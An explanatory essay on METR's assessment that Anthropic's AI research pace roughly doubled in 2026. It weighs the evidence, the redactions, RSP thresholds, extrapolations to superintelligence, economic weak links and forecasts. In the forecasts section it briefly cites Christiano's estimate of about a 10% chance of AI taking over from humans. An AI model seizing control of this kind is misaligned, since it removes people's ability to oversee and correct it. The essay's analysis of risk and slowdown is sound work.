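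The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 is more serious. The ratio would fall that far if Anthropic's pace before October 2025 had really been 36% higher, and METR acknowledges that the company's early growth may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR considered. The company's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison with other companies may hide some of its progress.

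The index also consists largely of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. It can also miss progress. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2, in Anthropic's August risk report, was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it the general skills that raise a score on the index.

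Few people had expected a doubling so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is still below threefold, and it covers only that company, but a threefold speedup is at the upper end of what METR considers possible for 2026.

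### Why METR credits AI

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, says it is confident that faster growth in this compute did not cause the doubling of the company's pace.

If training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of this growth into one, a 182-fold increase. If efficiency still only tripled, training compute would have had to grow roughly 61-fold in a year. Such a jump would have been obvious in Anthropic's records, though a smaller increase could have contributed to the speedup.

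Ruling out training compute leaves other explanations, such as more researchers, better data, more experiments or a lucky discovery. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Interviews and surveys suggested that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress, although METR found them hard to interpret. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and made few contributions on its own.

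The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not the share of Anthropic's research that AI did. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1, so the pace would have been about 1.8 with AI's contribution alone.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including some of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speedup, according to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra is a METR researcher but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

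Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate but not the argument behind the 80%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

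ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to keep the methods secret, but a company with a large financial interest in the outcome is still deciding which evidence the public can see.

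### What Anthropic said about its own pace

Anthropic's statements became less reassuring over the year. In February 2026, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence. It objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey that had a small sample and crude answer options, and that counted a missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the research itself.

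In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its models were starting to reach the top of its most concrete tests. A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

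KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR separately reviewed the August document in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

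According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in the document for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

That threshold comes from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

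Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's figures put the company close to it, but not clearly on either side. METR compared the new pace with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, slightly less than a doubling. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and it requires only a plausible link to AI, so it can reasonably be read as supporting Cotra's conclusion.

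Word choice also matters to investors and regulators. A company about to sell shares may want to advertise rapid progress, but it also has legal reasons to warn buyers about anything that could soon restrict its business. In his reply to METR, McCandlish promised a report on how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands relative to the threshold.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

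Cotra thinks a doubled pace is much more significant than it sounds. She works out how much faster researchers must have become, then asks what would happen if they kept speeding up.

Cotra starts with effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace of growth (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), and the total pace doubled to 2 while compute still contributed 0.5, methods would have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two thirds of the old pace, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

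Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important and can partly replace each other, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Without extra compute, doubling that rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

This range describes only what it takes to start the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help from AI to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary labour uplift may be about tenfold after several months, although she considers much higher and lower figures plausible. She compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would be less useful, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work as one person.

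Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers even more, which would produce better AI sooner. She writes that "if acceleration compounds", a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

The next table shows how much that condition matters. The pace starts at twice the old rate in every row, and the doubling times are invented.

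| What happens to the pace | Pace after a year (old pace = 1) | Progress during the year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2 | 2 |
| It doubles over 12 months | 4 | 2.9 |
| It doubles every 6 months | 8 | 4.3 |
| It doubles every 3 months | 32 | 10.8 |

If the pace of AI progress doubled and then stayed constant, each year would bring two years of ordinary progress. That would be remarkable, but few people would expect it to produce superintelligence. Cotra's conclusion requires the pace to keep rising quickly, so unless other inputs also grow faster, AI progress would have to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The extrapolation also requires a guess about how many years of ordinary progress separate today's systems from superintelligence, which METR didn't measure.

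### Whether the acceleration compounds

METR's benchmark estimate can't show whether the pace is still rising, because it gives a single average rate for the period since October 2025. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this finding.

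The growth in AI's share of the acceleration has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the pace was 1.9 throughout the year and AI's share of the extra 0.9 rose from 30% to 80%. AI's contribution would have grown from 0.27 to 0.72, while everything else shrank from 0.63 to 0.18. AI would have become much more useful, but only enough to offset the decline in other sources. Once those sources ran out, the total pace would rise if AI's contribution kept growing and stay flat if it levelled off.

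In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the speedup METR should credit to AI. He argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't address this, because experiments use compute outside the final training run. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra experiments, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

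He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Labour would have to rise about 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast on its own. If experimental compute also rose 2.5-fold above its earlier trend, labour would need to rise only 2.5-fold, which is about half as much and much easier to believe.

If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had enabled its researchers to use it, it is reasonable to credit AI with both when estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. But this doesn't help Cotra's extrapolation much, because chips for experiments cost money and take time to install. If the acceleration depends on them, it can't compound faster than the company can add compute. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI progress should consider restricting compute for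 research as well.

### More code is not the same as more progress

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, and that its typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

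The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the speed of research. If coding takes a third of a researcher's time, an AI system that did all of it instantly would make the researcher only 1.5 times as productive. The amount of code also rises if AI writes longer programs or makes it easier to try bad ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

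Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If each line is as useful and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

A simple example shows where the argument could fail. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time coding and half thinking, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of thought. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all day thinking but would produce only twice as much useful code. So an eightfold increase in code means either that extra code can partly replace thinking or that much of it isn't useful. A commenter on the forum version of Kwa's post describes something close to the second possibility, saying their team can test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often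 as before.

Anthropic measures results more directly by asking each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is real progress, but on a task with a clear score, unlike choosing which models to train and on what.

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The share measures how much work people delegate, which is closer to research than lines of code are. But if researchers delegate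 the easiest work first, they could gain much less than 26% suggests, and the remaining work would be harder to automate.

### What researchers say about their own productivity

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each generation of models. The first figure in the table comes from heavy users of the model, and wunan highlighted it in a LessWrong post quoting METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk. The last two come from METR's assessment. The Claude Mythos 5 figure follows from The Indian Express' description of the October average as double the earlier one.

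| Date | Model | Self-reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2-fold, mean over 3-fold |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4-fold |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6-fold |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's most capable internal model | About 12-fold |

These surveys covered different people and used different methods, so the trend is only suggestive. METR treated the October figure as very weak evidence, because staff answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, without much thought. Wijk suspected that even the 2025 figures were too high.

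In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposed a strict way to interpret such claims. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up and having its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were already that useful.

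The twelvefold figure is still compatible with a doubled pace of progress. In Cotra's model, twelve times as much labour makes research on methods about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). If methods contributed half of the old pace, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast as before. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra could choose the weights in the model and the survey answers are unreliable. But the calculation shows that a researcher could truthfully report a very large speedup at a company that was progressing only twice as fast.

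People may also report speed when asked about value. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work to themselves, their teams or their managers. If AI cuts a day of drawing charts to ten minutes, the task is dozens of times faster, but the gain in value may be tiny if nobody would otherwise have bothered to draw them. The workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, much lower than those reported by Anthropic's staff.

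In a randomised trial from early 2025, METR let experienced software developers use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. We can infer little from this about the far better models of late 2026, but it is a strong reason not to trust self-reports without checking them.

Repeating the trial has become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some left out tasks that they would have hated to do by hand (METR, 2026). These are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the newer experiments may understate the gain, whereas self-reports probably overstate it. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments in which developers would be more likely to follow the rules.

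OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between what agents do and how fast models improve. Its agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, and the company has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. But on its own version of the capabilities index, its models have improved only slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. If the agents' growing success has sped up OpenAI's research, any effect on its models is still too small to see clearly in these scores.

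## The pace of change a person would live through

In July 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that AI had had few effects on ordinary life. Most people used AI every day, but they still commuted to work, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck. AI had not significantly disrupted employment, he wrote, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as it had before October 2025.

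It takes several steps for a better AI model to change how people live. People and companies have to start using the model and reorganise their work around it. The new way of working then has to produce more or better goods and services, and these have to change daily life. A delay at any step holds up the ones after it.

### From a better model to a different life

Companies don't automatically use AI for everything it can do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people could keep their jobs even after AI can do the same work at the same cost, because of regulation or because new technology spreads slowly.

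The share of US companies telling the Census Bureau that they use AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, a 2.6-fold increase. In the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon on METR's tasks grew 61-fold. The comparison is a little unfair, because a share cannot exceed 100% and a company counts only once however much it uses AI. The Bureau has since widened its question, so its newer, higher figures are not directly comparable with these.

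Price is unlikely to stop companies from using AI's older abilities. According to Mollick, the cost of a correct answer on an exam that stumps graduate students has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A company still has to check that the system is reliable enough, connect it to its own records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Revenue is another rough measure of adoption, since it shows how much people will pay to use AI. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, includes a discussion of why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A chip shortage could explain part of the slowdown, but customers may also have been taking longer to find uses for each new model.

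Reorganising work can take longer than buying the technology. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took two more decades to reach about half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

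AI can spread faster than this because most of its users don't need a new building. Mollick delegated the research and charts for an article to AI agents and got them in minutes instead of hours. He could change how he worked in a day because nobody else had to agree. A hospital or a bank also has to change its rules, contracts and training.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the claim that superintelligence will arrive soon from the claim that it will transform the world soon after. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Someone can therefore expect very capable AI within a few years but expect daily life to change more slowly.

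### One slow task in ten

The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research came up earlier, thinks that AI could eventually speed up economic growth but that "weak links" will delay the speedup. A weak link is a task that limits how much the other tasks can achieve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

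Suppose an office needs ten hours of staff time to handle a house sale, one hour for each of ten tasks. AI takes over the tasks one by one and does them instantly and for free. The staff use the time they save to handle more sales.

| Tasks automated | Staff hours per sale | Sales per ten staff hours | Gain from the latest task automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | |
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 20% |
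| 8 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 100% |

With nine tasks automated, the office can complete ten sales in the time it used to need for one. Making the AI a thousand times better at those nine tasks would not increase output, because each sale still takes an hour of a person's time. The table also shows why Jones expects the large gains to come late. Automating the ninth task alone doubles output, as does automating the first five together.

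The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If it became free and unlimited, and people used the freed resources to produce more of everything else, the country would be only about 2% richer (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive.

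The preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) traces past growth to the same process. On individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If a tenth of all tasks moved to machines with a three-point advantage, overall annual growth would at first rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

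*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's paper, which finds that AI would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and that any explosive growth might not show up in the data until the next century. Spread over 14 years, a 4% gain adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) likewise reads Jones's essay as a case for modest effects in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving very rapidly.

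In the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30%. Incomes would double every 5.7 years at 13% and every 2.6 years at 30%, compared with every 35 years at 2%.

Today's modest productivity growth can't settle this disagreement because, as in the house-sale example, output can grow slowly at first even if the office is only a few years from automating everything. What matters more is how soon AI and robots can do the last tasks, or how easily companies can redesign their work to avoid them. An office might, for example, drop a client meeting that exists only out of habit. Weak links are a good reason not to infer an economic boom from progress in a few fields, but they are weaker evidence about what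 happens once few of them remain.

Weak links don't delay harm from AI, and Jones warns that they may even speed it up, because damaging one link can disrupt the whole chain. An AI system that excels only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. A person might therefore live through a major AI disaster before seeing much of the economic benefit.

### If only code and mathematics speed up

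AI abilities have improved very unevenly. Mollick writes that AI went from terrible to superhuman at math problems in 30 months, but still writes long texts badly. He adds that even where AI is excellent, small gaps in its abilities create a large need for people.

Self-improvement could widen this difference if it mainly speeds up progress on the abilities that help with AI research, as Cunningham and colleagues expect in the near term. A method that makes models much better at optimising code may do little for their ability to run a care home. Progress could then speed up on every measure AI companies use for their research while most people notice only a modest change.

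The economist John Quiggin considers a similar outcome slightly more plausible than AI taking over the economy. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he describes a future in which AI radically transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others largely unaffected. That would still bring large benefits, but most of the money invested in AI data centres would be lost.

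Quiggin argues that the effect of cheaper computation on average income depends largely on how demand responds. If the price halves and customers buy twice as much, their spending stays the same. This is roughly what has happened for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. If customers buy only 50% more each time the price halves, their spending falls by a quarter, and even very fast progress in computing matters less and less to average income.

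Progress in code and mathematics could still spread to other fields, because they use both. Better software can help an engineer design a battery faster, for instance. But someone then has to build and test the battery, and a factory has to produce it, so the pace of progress again depends on slower tasks.

### Sudden change from steady progress

In Noahpinion in November 2026, Smith argues that change will be very large even without an intelligence explosion. He writes that in three years AI has gone from failing to add numbers to solving problems that defeated mathematicians, and that nobody counts this as an explosion. If progress continues at this steady rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years and to "basically look like a god within our lifetimes".

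Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. A new technology usually becomes worth adopting once it reaches a certain level of usefulness, and productivity in that line of work then rises rapidly for a short time. Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines that found this pattern, and he calls these bursts "little local Singularities".

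Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, and AI transforms each one over two years once it is good enough at that job. If AI becomes good enough at 2.5 more occupations each year, it takes 40 years to cover all 100, and national statistics show a gradual trend. But a translator or an accountant still sees most of a career's worth of change in two years. If AI covers all 100 in ten years, everyone has friends and relatives whose jobs are changing at the same time.

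This pattern would explain why Smith could see so little change in July and still expect so much. The pattern is well supported for individual technologies, but his forecast also requires AI to become good enough at most jobs. He thinks current AI methods can also master robotics and other physical work, but the evidence for this is much thinner than for mathematics.

### The record since 1920

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress this century assumed that the pace doubles every decade. Productivity is one test of how far such a trend reached the economy. The table uses US Bureau of Labor Statistics growth rates for output per hour in American business outside farming. The last column gives the average yearly gain, with output per hour in 2000 set to 100.

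| Period | Growth per year | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2007 | 2.7% | 2.9 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 2.0 |
| 2019 to 2024 | about 1.8% | 2.7 |

Productivity kept growing after the early 2000s, but its absolute yearly gain fell by about a third and had not fully recovered by 2024. Someone who predicted in the early 2000s that productivity would never again rise as slowly as it did then was wrong within a few years. If the yearly gain had doubled every decade, it would have been about ten by the early 2020s.

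In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon similarly argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique because electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and other inventions transformed almost every part of life at once. Later innovations, he argues, mostly affected entertainment, communication and information. A person born in 1880 could grow up with horses and oil lamps and live to see the first Moon landing, while someone who grew up in the 1960s would find much of a modern kitchen familiar.

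By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014. If each rate had been steady, the yearly gain in output per hour would have dropped by about 42% in 1970 and not regained its earlier peak until about 2004. A prediction made in 1970 that change would never be this slow again would then have been wrong about productivity for those 34 years.

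Productivity statistics miss some benefits, such as free online services. Gordon accepts this but argues that the statistics missed even more in the earlier period, when people gained clean water and much longer lives. A more serious problem with using his account as a guide to AI is that no earlier technology could take over intellectual work in general. The record shows that rapid progress in computing doesn't have to speed up the economy, but we can't infer from it what happens if machines learn to do nearly every job.

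### Sixty more years

Steady growth in income per person compounds. Jones notes that American growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, which multiplies income about 19-fold. At the same rate, a person with 60 more years to live would see both average income and its yearly gain in dollars multiply by 3.3. The yearly gain in dollars has therefore kept rising for 150 years, apart from recessions and slow decades, though few people living through it would have called this an acceleration.

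AI's inputs have grown far faster. If effective compute tripled every year for 60 years, it would grow by a factor of 3<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Tripling can't continue that long, because money and electricity would run out and chips would reach their physical limits long before then. Suppose instead that effective compute triples every year for ten years and then grows 1.4-fold a year. In the table, both effective compute and its absolute pace start at 1.

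| Years from now | Effective compute | Absolute pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.6 months |
| 10, just before the slowdown | 59,000 | 59,000 | 7.6 months |
| 10, just after the slowdown | 59,000 | 18,000 | 2.1 years |
| 13.5 | 192,000 | 59,000 | 2.1 years |
| 20 | 1.7 million | 520,000 | 2.1 years |
| 60 | 1.2 trillion | 370 billion | 2.1 years |

The slowdown cuts the absolute pace by almost 70%. But effective compute is already so high that growth of 40% a year brings the pace back to its old peak after about three and a half years, and the pace keeps rising for the rest of the person's life. Proportional growth is fastest in the first decade, when effective compute doubles almost 16 times, compared with about five times in each later decade.

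If growth fell to 2% a year instead, the absolute pace would take about 200 years to return to its peak, longer than the person would live. Just after the slowdown, though, the pace would still be over 1,000 times today's. It would fall below today's only if growth dropped to about 0.002% a year. After ten years of tripling, the claim that today's absolute pace is the slowest is almost impossible to refute, even if progress has nearly stopped by any ordinary standard.

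### Which pace people notice

People experience effective compute only through what AI can do, and ability rises by a roughly fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the example above, the index would gain about seven points a year in the first decade and two a year after that. Someone who judges AI by its new abilities would notice a slowdown in year ten and might never see the earlier pace return.

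An extra $1,000 a year makes more difference to someone who earns $20,000 than to someone who earns $200,000, so economists often assume that equal percentage increases in income matter about equally. If that is right, growth of 2% a year feels steady, even though the gain in dollars gets larger every year.

For some changes, the absolute amount matters more. A treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year is just as valuable if earlier treatments have already saved millions. But such gains are often limited. If a washing machine saves a family ten hours of laundry a week, later inventions can't save those same hours again.

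People also notice disruption, such as having to learn a new job or move to another city, and might count how often it happens to them. Neither effective compute nor average income measures that. For AI abilities and income, the growth rate is probably the better guide to what people feel. By that standard, steady compounding would make today's pace typical. Today's pace would be the slowest only if growth rates kept rising.

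### How far apart the forecasts are

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, several well-known forecasters expected growth rates to rise very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

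The group calculates from METR's figures that AI progress has been 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, putting it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Extending the trend in Anthropic's measure of how much of its research AI has automated gives a date of late 2027, and extending the trend in staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the group keeps only the runs of its own model that match the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date is February 2027. Adding an estimate for May 2026 makes the predicted dates later.

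These methods don't provide independent confirmation, because METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind that report. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of the observed speedup below 4%. A model that gave such low odds to what happened may also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

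Forecasters have moved their dates a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August he still gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029.

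Christiano told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He puts the chance that AI will take over from humans in that time at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Patel himself predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*).

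In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone will set off a runaway acceleration within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

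Larger surveys have produced later dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. When the researchers considered whole occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Changing the wording of the question moved the date by almost 70 years, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

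| Forecast | What it predicts | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |

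The survey predates the first reasoning models, so its participants might give earlier dates now. But the people making the earliest forecasts belong to a small community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in that community, most people expect extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. It also reports that OpenAI released richer data than Anthropic and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress.

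For someone with 60 years left to live, most of this disagreement is about the first 20. A 25-year-old would be 39 in 2040 and 46 in 2047. Whether the date is 2027 or 2047 matters greatly for which career to train for, but either would leave most of that person's adult life ahead.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also slow AI deliberately. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." The AI Futures Project calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

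By late November 2026, the discussion had turned to how to measure and enforce a slower pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published figures showing how its models' perplexity improved during pre-training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to pace development. The figures would be easier to check than a company's own view of how much AI speeds up its research, but they could miss gains from reinforcement learning.

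Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, according to Mother Jones. For now, outside auditors such as METR can inspect an AI company only on terms the company allows.

A pause on algorithms alone would slow progress but not stop it. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would also grow 4.5-fold a year, down from the 13.5-fold estimated earlier. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly three fifths of the old rate. The effect would be larger if AI is starting to speed up its own development, because the pause would also interrupt that feedback loop.

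Smith thinks slowing AI would achieve little if an intelligence explosion is possible. Halving the rate of progress might delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and he doubts that governments could stop progress completely. He accepts that slower progress could help safety research catch up if AI improves steadily. A few more years could also make a large difference to people whose jobs are changing, since a company can retrain staff or let them retire much more easily over five years than over one.

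How regulation affects daily life depends on whether governments slow the development of AI or only its use. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even if AI research sped up. Models would keep improving while hospitals, schools and courts waited for permission to use them. If a government restricted a technology for five years and then lifted the restrictions all at once, people could face five years of change within a few months.
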